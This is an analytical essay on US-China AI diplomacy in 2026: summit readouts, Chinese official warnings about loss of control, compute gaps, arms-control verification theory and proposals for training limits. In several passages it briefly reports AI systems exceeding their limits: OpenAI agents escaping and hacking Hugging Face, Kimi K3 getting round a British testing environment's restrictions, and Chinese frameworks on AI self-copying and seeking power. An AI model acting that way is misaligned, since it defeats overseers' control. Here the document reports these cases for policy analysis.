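### Spoken and written results in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include an exchange on testing, so at that point the exchange was an American hope.

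Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the same day as their three-way meeting with Putin on nuclear weapons. China's readout in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) contains one sentence on AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Read strictly, Xinhua's readout records a request from Xi about AI but no reply from Trump. Xinhua reported that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but on AI it reported only what Xi thought they should do. It quoted Trump on the general state of relations and on Taiwan.

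The American account is almost the reverse. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails but did not specify any. Bessent gave the only detail. On CNBC on 20 November, he described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, which he considered one of the trip's main achievements. China's readout does not mention this agreement, and Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

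Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In the interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid that automatic setting, which goes further than American policy on autonomous weapons ever has, while the second would allow it and much else. Bessent probably meant the second, weaker version, since he repeated it later in the interview, but only a written text could settle the matter.

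The understanding that Bessent described is much broader than Biden's Lima statement, which dealt mainly with the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it has much weaker support. A later American president can point to what Beijing itself published about the Lima agreement, but cannot hold Beijing to a television interview by an American Treasury Secretary in the same way. If a Chinese drone boat sank a ship next year with no human involved, Beijing could truthfully say that it had never published a promise on the subject.

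On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He warned that regulation could get in the way of innovation, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported. This could be consistent with the talk of guardrails. He may accept an understanding with Xi on AI while rejecting rules that 190 governments helped write, just as in 1987 he wanted the two superpowers to settle the nuclear question for everyone else. That would be evidence that he approaches AI the way he approaches nuclear weapons, even if he does not fear it in the same way.

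### Whether the dialogue met, and who runs it

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. On 17 November, a day before the Shenzhen summit opened, they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes, and no public sign of a meeting has appeared since. Most likely no formal session took place, because Xinhua reported the September session promptly and China had good reason to publicise another. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue.

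A delay of a few weeks would not matter much on its own, but it looks worse because the two governments also agreed to a second round under Biden and never held it. Trump and Xi have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

The choice of officials may matter more than the date. National security and diplomatic officials led the American side under Biden, but Bessent has handled most of the work under Trump, and the September session was part of the trade consultations. Bessent is close to Trump and meets senior Chinese officials regularly, so he can get decisions that the Geneva delegation could not. He also obtained the incident channel within a few months of the Beijing summit, while Biden's officials never announced one.

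The disadvantage is that AI safety is now negotiated alongside tariffs, rare earths and chips. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, Wu reported, and its future is on the agenda in Miami. If the trade talks go badly, either side could suspend the AI talks to apply pressure, as China did with nuclear risk talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. It is also odd that the only public account of an understanding on military AI came from the Treasury, since military officers would have to carry it out and none has said what it requires of them.

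Sarah Kreps, who helped develop the model of why senators trust hawks, told ABC News after the September summit that the rivalry over AI makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Which dangers the agreements address

The table sorts the results since 2023 by the kind of AI danger that each would reduce if the two governments carried it out.

| Result | Form | Danger it addresses |
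|---|---|---|
| AI talks announced at Woodside, 2023, and held in Geneva, 2024 | Written by both sides | AI risks in general; the American side stressed misuse |
| Human control of nuclear use, Lima, 2024 | Written by both sides | Military accidents |
| Protocol on non-state actors, Beijing, May 2026 | Spoken by Bessent | Misuse |
| AI dialogue, Washington, September 2026 | Written by both sides | Unspecified |
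| AI incident channel, Washington, September 2026 | Written by both sides | Loss of control, and military accidents that follow from it |
| Memorandum on military crises, September 2026 | Both sides agreed to sign it | Military accidents, with or without AI |
| "Joint guardrails", Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken by Trump | Unspecified |
| Human involvement in military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken by Bessent | Military accidents |

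Military accidents have received the most attention, which fits the narrow view. But the same thing happened under Biden, who had wider worries, so the pattern is better evidence of what China and the United States can agree on than of what Trump fears.

Both governments say they want to prevent the misuse of AI, but after three summits, no text that both have published commits them to do anything about it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The other possible subjects it lists for the dialogue are malfunctions of advanced systems and systemic risks.

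No result in the table reduces the danger of falling behind a rival, and none easily could, because each country avoids that danger by staying ahead, which is what the other fears. Tsinghua's list has no category for this danger, although Trump talks about it more than any other.

The remaining danger, loss of control, is the closest to the existential risk that researchers worry about. Only the incident channel deals with it directly, and that channel would help only after a model had escaped. The channel does show that somebody in the American government, apparently Bessent, thought such an escape likely enough to prepare for. Bessent was negotiating it in the same month that his president called alarm about AI a conspiracy.

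## Do China and Russia see AI as a shared danger?

The broad view's fourth premise is that the president thinks the rival shares the danger. Trump and Chinese state-backed media had each dismissed the alarm about AI as a trick to help the other country win, so each side could suspect the other of warning about a danger it didn't believe in. Trump has far more evidence of China's view than of Russia's, because Chinese officials have been writing about loss of control since 2024.

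### Official warnings since 2024

In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the drafting of an AI safety framework. The framework said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. The regulator's 2025 edition added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. In May 2026 the regulator also jointly issued guidelines that require AI agent developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Xi told a conference in Shanghai that July that AI should "always remain under human control", a phrase he later used with Trump.

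The framework's third edition, published in English as well as Chinese in September 2026, said that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should watch whether it could exceed human control. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, thinks the English version was clearly meant for Western readers. Even if so, the regulator had raised the same danger two years earlier, before OpenAI's agents escaped and before Trump returned to office, so Beijing did not invent the worry to bargain with him.

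### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Most of the risks Qing lists are familiar, such as forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military command software that leaves officers less time to decide. But Qing goes much further in one sentence, writing that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival.

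An intelligence explosion usually means that AI abilities grow very fast once AI systems start improving AI. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the journal's term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". But the words about unexpected goals and human survival are hard to read loosely.

Qing argues that such risks ignore borders and spread too quickly for any country to manage alone, which is close to a Chinese version of the fourth premise. Qing attributes the lack of cooperation to countries taking years to agree on technical standards, working through too many separate forums, and endorsing the same slogans while disagreeing about what they require. Qing most sharply criticizes "individual countries" that impose one round of export controls after another and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and blames them for destroying the trust that the great powers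 would need to control military AI or assess risks together.

The remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing recommends building trust by starting with subjects that nobody finds sensitive, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Qing also wants red lines, technical monitoring and emergency plans, but asks governments to leave industry room to experiment, and compares AI to a fine horse that people must learn to ride. Qing does not call for slowing down. Starting with such mild measures suggests that Qing does not mean the sentence about human survival literally, unless Qing thinks Washington would agree to nothing else.

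According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. In the same post, jacquesthibs cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. But the editors were evidently comfortable with the warning, because the journal's website repeated it on 27 November, after the summit. That article, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), reproduces the first part of the essay almost word for word.

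Other Chinese officials and writers accept that the danger is real but blame other countries for it. In July the journal's website had published Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?* (2026), about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Zhong retells Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal, and concludes that more and more people consider loss of control a real risk. Zhong blames American policy for the incident, saying that it leaves AI to the market and puts too little emphasis on safety. Refusing to develop AI is the only response that Zhong rules out completely.

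Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, does not mention human extinction in his essay of 13 September (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). He was most concerned about people using deepfakes and influence campaigns to upset social stability, and then about cyberattacks. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to the Straits Times. An American model that attacks Chinese networks on an American's instructions is a danger only to China. Chen might be very interested in limits on such models, but Washington would have no matching fear to negotiate over.

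### What the laboratories are building

Chinese companies are trying to build the self-improving systems Qing wrote about. In an internal letter in July 2026, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), set out a two-year plan. Its four priorities were long tasks, groups of agents that manage themselves, models that train themselves completely, and safety governance. Two days earlier, the company had raised HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion) by selling new shares and intended to spend the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). Tang has since called recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work, while acknowledging that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder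 warns of limits* (2026).

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, likewise combines ambition with warnings. Thompson (2026) reports in *How China Thinks About AI* that a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors revealed his commitment to AGI. He also co-wrote a paper that describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy", Thorbecke notes. American laboratories do the same, so this is no particular sign of Chinese insincerity, but it means that neither the Chinese nor the American government can point to its own companies as proof of restraint.

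Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". On that reasoning, China would share the danger only after it had caught up, and any agreement to slow down before then would be premature. But in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round the restrictions of a British government testing environment, so Chinese laboratories may already be advanced enough to face these risks.

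Some Chinese firms may accept that the danger is real but leave others to address it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can build on the hard work American companies are doing on alignment and security. This plan makes commercial sense for a company a few months behind, but it depends on the Americans finding solutions and publishing them.

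In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu gave a more personal account. He expected AI to match him at his specialised programming within six months to a year. He carried on because other companies would do the work anyway, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Many American researchers give almost the same reasons for their work, but name China instead of Anthropic.

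### Doubts about sincerity

Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve many industries, under a policy called "AI+". People in American AI circles have long judged each new result by whether it brings AGI closer, but China's leaders have not been drawn to that view. If Sheehan is right, the official warnings come from a government that has not decided how much to fear AI. Chinese leaders might become more worried as evidence accumulates, but Trump would be wrong to assume that Xi already worries about superintelligence, as researchers use the term, as much as Anthropic's staff do.

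One reason for the difference, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, is that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans expect software to improve itself very quickly. China has many robot makers and too few chips, while the United States has many chips and too few robot makers, so people in each country expect the kind of AI their country is equipped to build. People who expect gradual progress have less cause to fear a sudden loss of control and may see less need for an emergency agreement.

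Chinese distrust of American warnings also has some basis. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published a paper arguing that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in the export controls to come within a few months of American models. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the paper as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. Four months later, Anthropic's head asked the whole industry to slow down. Someone could sincerely hold both positions, since a person who fears careless development will want fewer developers. From Beijing, however, the call for a general slowdown looks much like the earlier call to slow China. Even in London, Krasodomski (2026), writing for Chatham House in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took Anthropic's warning seriously but did not want it to become a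 pretext for entrenching American laboratories.

Americans have their own reasons for doubt. Thorbecke recalls that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon tried a crisis line to its Chinese counterparts and Beijing declined the call. Even if both countries see AI as a shared danger, the new channel for AI incidents will have the same weakness, because it only helps if both sides answer. Chinese leaders have tended to see such lines as a safety net that lets the American military take more risks near China's coast. They might similarly suspect that an AI incident channel makes it easier for American companies to release dangerous models.

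The Chinese evidence therefore moderately supports the fourth premise. Chinese officials have described loss of control as a danger to everyone in several documents over two years, and have given developers of AI agents some rules about it. But neither they nor Trump's government have accepted slower progress for their own country because of it.

### Why China refuses nuclear limits

China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because, it says, its arsenal of about 600 warheads is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Having a small arsenal is a real military problem, though China's argument can also sound like an excuse for building more, and the Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. Some invented numbers can illustrate the problem.

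A freeze at present numbers would leave the larger powers secure but keep China's arsenal small enough that an enemy might think a first strike could work. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of a country's warheads, China would have 30 of its 600 left, while a country with 5,000 would have 250. If the attacker's missile shield then stopped 25, 5 Chinese warheads would get through, compared with 225 from the larger arsenal. Trump's Golden Dome missile shield makes this worse from China's point of view. Inspections would also hurt China more, because a country with few missiles relies partly on keeping their locations secret.

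None of this explains why China also broke off the nuclear risk talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, since those talks would not have reduced its arsenal. American and Chinese officials had resumed arms control consultations only in November 2023, after almost five years without any. Better communication in a crisis would have protected China too, so Beijing was treating the talks as a favour to Washington that it could withdraw.

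China may well treat talks on AI in the same way. Sun Xiaobo, the diplomat who led the Chinese side in the 2023 consultations, is now the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI. In May 2026 Trump was holding back an arms package for Taiwan, which Davenport reported was worth about $14 billion. If he approved a sale on that scale, China might no longer be willing to discuss AI, even though the shared danger would be unchanged.

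### Computing power and warheads compared

A country that is behind will generally resist a freeze, because a freeze makes a temporary gap permanent. Whether this applies to AI depends partly on how far behind China is. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

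Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and counted the cooling units on the roofs. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the size and number of the coolers show roughly how much power the machines inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was about 113,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, American chips that researchers use as a standard unit.

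| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | About 600 | More than 5,000 | Roughly 12% |
| Horinger and Colossus 2, in H100-equivalents | About 81,000 | About 1.1 million | 7% |

The estimate for Horinger is rough. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The comparison also covers two sites, not two countries, though Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In another Epoch AI article, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

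By these measures, China is about as far behind in computing power as it is in warheads, or further. If Trump proposed that neither country add AI chips, Xi would object for the same reason he objects to a freeze on warheads, and probably more strongly.

The parallel also fails because Chinese companies can rent foreign chips over the internet, while no country can rent warheads. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that these companies will use foreign cloud computing equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, so anyone who counted only the chips in China would badly underestimate what Chinese laboratories can train.

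China also trails America by much less in AI models than in chips. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, according to Stanford University figures cited by Fudan University. Chinese engineers can learn from published research, and they have become good at getting more from fewer chips. They can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a way of copying a rival's technology that doesn't exist for nuclear warheads.

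The effect of a freeze on AI therefore depends on what the two countries freeze. A freeze on chips would preserve the American lead. But if China were nine months behind and the two countries agreed that nobody would build a model more capable than today's best American one, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could keep going for about nine months, until they caught up. A country that is behind should welcome such a limit, just as China would lose nothing from an equal cap of 5,000 warheads.

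China has not responded to calls for a slowdown in that spirit. Thorbecke reports that Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold China back. A pause at the frontier would hold back the leader first, so being behind doesn't explain this reaction. Chinese officials may not believe that American companies would stop, or may expect Washington to turn any pause into a freeze on chips. They may also want the economic benefits of better AI more than they fear losing control of it. Only the last explanation would mean that China doesn't see AI as a shared danger, and outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right.

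### Chips as leverage and grievance

Washington can restrict China's computing power without China's agreement, which it could never do with Soviet missiles. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the full amount would have equaled roughly nine Horingers in computing power. Being able to allow or block sales of that size gives a president considerable leverage.

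Beijing saw the offer partly as an insult. The sellers had to pay a share of the revenue to the American government and send the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. When the chips did not ship, American officials blamed the buyers. Scholars at Fudan University thought this confused cause and effect. Shipments can be observed, unlike a leader's fear, and the scholars called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks.

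Bessent, by contrast, said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this was also why China was interested in guardrails. He may be right about why China is interested. But the lead gives Washington little to bargain with, because it would have to sell China chips in return for concessions, and the sales would shrink the lead. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said after the Beijing summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. If Trump agrees with him, lifting export controls is not really on offer, and Xi would gain nothing by making safety concessions to get them lifted.

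China is also trying to rely less on American chips. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments there in 2025, according to Fudan University. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia, because the controls also cover the equipment it would need. So American leverage and the resentment it causes will probably last several more years.

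In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls again. This was part of a broader effort that month. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the American government and AI companies acted together against the smuggling of Nvidia chips, Chinese firms' rental of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and the use of American models' outputs as training data. Parekh thinks the American lead could grow to about nine months, from between three and six.

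These measures may be good policy. Smuggling breaks American law, and a country that believed AI could escape control might reasonably want fewer laboratories working at the frontier. But they undercut the message that Trump took to Shenzhen. His government was asking China to cooperate against a common danger in the same week that it treated Chinese AI as the danger. Qing's essay, which appeared that week, blamed export controls for the lack of cooperation. The Commerce Department had given Xi a fairly clear sign that Trump saw AI mainly as a race rather than a shared danger.

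### What Russia adds

Putin's best-known remark on AI dates from September 2017, when he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Trump said almost the same thing with "Whoever wins with AI wins." In the 2017 talk, Putin also mentioned threats that were hard to predict, and promised that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the world, as it shares its nuclear technology. At an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, he argued that a ban on AI was impossible because others would develop it elsewhere. His remarks are about which countries will lead in AI and which will depend on others, and they include no statement about human survival like Qing's.

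Russia has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons for years. Its diplomats argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient and that each country should decide for itself how people control its weapons. Unlike the United States, Britain and France, Russia apparently has not publicly promised to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons.

Such a promise from Russia would be worth having. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Russian commanders have said that the system remains in service, and a future government might be tempted to give software more of the officers' job. An American agreement with China on nuclear command would not bind Russia, which has about as many warheads as the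 United States.

Russia matters much less to the development of advanced AI. Nvidia stopped selling to the country in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and the models from Russian companies such as Sberbank and Yandex are well behind the best American and Chinese ones. If the United States and China agreed on how to train and test the most powerful systems, a Russian signature would change very little for now. Putin could also ask for something on Ukraine or sanctions in return for signing.

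He still has reasons to want to take part in the talks. AP reported that he called the three-way format in Shenzhen "useful and substantive", and as long as three leaders discuss AI together, Russia counts as one of three AI powers. Russia can also do harm without a leading laboratory, because its forces and hackers can download open Chinese models. Beijing could do more to prevent that than Moscow would, by changing what Chinese companies release.

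It therefore made sense for Trump to discuss warheads with both Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, but AI guardrails with only one of them. He would need both leaders, however, to address AI in nuclear command.

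## Can limits on AI be defined and checked?

The broad view's last premise is that there are terms each side can check. Many nuclear talks failed for lack of such terms, and political scientists have a good explanation of why.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals that accepted equal limits could be as safe as before and considerably richer, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, does not fully explain this, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. In their mathematical model, rivals can always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspection reveals only whether a country is cheating.

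Real inspectors learn much more than that. Someone who visits a military base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspection has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. But it also has to reveal so little else that the inspecting country would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it learned, which they call the security requirement.

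These requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country gains 20 points by cheating undetected and loses 10 if caught. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds two-thirds. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 6 points to the inspecting country, which will break it if it could gain more by using what its inspectors learn.

| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Average gain from cheating | Inspecting country's gain from what it learns, if the weapon is far from other secrets | The same, if the weapon is on a secret base |
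|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 30% | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to declared sites | 70% | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | −8.5 | 12 | 15 |

Visits to declared sites are enough to deter cheating, and safe enough to accept, if the weapon is far from other secrets. If it is on a secret base, neither satellites nor visits work, because satellites miss too much cheating and any visit reveals too much. Better satellites could make an agreement workable in that case, since they would catch more cheating without anyone entering the base.

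Cold War negotiators mostly limited things they could count from outside, such as missile silos. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspectors. The INF Treaty did include inspections on both sides' territory, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to a change in how much the two governments thought inspectors would expose.

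Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Coe and Vaynman think that domestic opposition to arms control mostly follows from the same problem, because hawks object when inspections are too weak. The Senate's votes don't fit this so well, since most Republican senators voted against New START even though it provided for regular inspections. But the theory explains a good deal about which agreements governments manage to sign in the first place.

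### Telling military from civilian uses

Nearly every technology that treaties have limited also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that this is an obstacle only because it changes the information an agreement requires. Inspectors have to look more closely when outsiders can't easily tell military uses from civilian ones, and they see more secrets when the technology is widespread in the armed forces and the economy. Agreements are least likely when both are true.

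Applied to missiles and AI, the two theories give roughly these results.

| Object of the limit | Can an inspector tell what is forbidden? | What else might the inspector learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Usually, from their size and launchers | The layout and weaknesses of some bases |
| AI chips | An inspector can count them but not see their purpose | The size of a company's operations |
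| Training runs | With difficulty, because the same chips also serve customers | Training methods, which companies guard closely |
| Model weights | Only by testing the model | Possibly the whole model |
| Software in nuclear command | Only by examining the software | How to deceive or disable the other side's deterrent |

Of the parts of AI that an agreement could limit, chips are the most like missiles, because they are physical objects made in a few factories. Model weights, the numbers set during training, are the least like missiles, because they fit on a few hard drives and a thief can copy them while leaving the original in place. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles in front of each other's inspectors under the INF Treaty, but a government can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

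The military agreements that look easiest to sign are among the hardest to check, which is a problem for the narrow view. To check Biden and Xi's promise of human control over nuclear weapons, American experts would have to study the software through which Xi would order a nuclear strike, and Chinese experts would have to study Trump's. Neither government could safely allow that. Bessent's understanding on human involvement in major military operations would also be hard to check, because an officer could switch a drone from human to automatic control in seconds once the inspectors had left.

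### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments faced a similar problem with atomic energy right after the Second World War, since a country could use uranium for power stations or for bombs. Early in 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop governments from diverting uranium to bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any government that mined uranium on its own would then be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to judge what it meant to do with the uranium.

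Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan at the United Nations on 14 June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the new system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy any they had, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs in return for a promise it could not check.

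The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the vote achieved nothing, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Coe and Vaynman's theory fits much of this. Foreigners surveying the Soviet Union for uranium would have learned a lot about a secretive country that was militarily weaker than it looked. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb, and he might well have rejected any plan that stopped him from getting one, even with better inspections.

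In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from these years for AI. They found that people will support radical schemes for international control when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that this support can be tenuous, and some of it comes cynically from people who expect the scheme to fail and want the other side to take the blame. They also thought that politically skilled technical experts could be very influential, and that the public could push governments towards cooperation but was poorly informed and easy to manipulate.

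Their warning about secrecy seems particularly relevant. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to catch up, but it took only four. Officials who believed in a long monopoly had little reason to offer better terms. Estimates of the American lead in AI are much shorter, but they also depend on information that companies and governments keep secret.

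The argument over who goes first would probably come back too. Washington would want to inspect Chinese data centres before it told American companies to stop training, and Beijing would want the training stopped, or the chip controls lifted, before it allowed inspections.

### A cap on computing power

To avoid judging intentions, most draft AI agreements limit the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a cap of 10²⁶ operations. The cap would restrict less over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two years.

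The table shows how long such a training run would take on Nvidia H100 chips if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 40% of its maximum.

| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 9½ months | About 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | About 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days |
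| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 32 hours | 13 days |

The cap would therefore do less every year, even if everybody obeyed it, and it might start out too high. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic has revealed that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had assumed these models needed far more.

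Negotiators could lower the cap sixfold each year, but then it would cover more and more companies and eventually university laboratories. They also wouldn't know in advance how much the cap needed to fall the next year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that one measure of OpenAI's progress had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. If better algorithms caused much of this, a sixfold cut may already be too small.

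Another answer is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check such a restriction. This would be much harder than counting chips, because a few people with a whiteboard and modest computing power can come up with a good idea.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring how good a model is rather than how much computing power went into it. A language model predicts text in small pieces called tokens, giving each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how poor these predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 is a loss of about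 0.69, and a lower loss means better predictions.

A more efficient algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if the computing power stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would cover algorithmic improvements that a cap on operations would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of between about 0.68 and 0.70, according to a passage in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He wanted developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading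 a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

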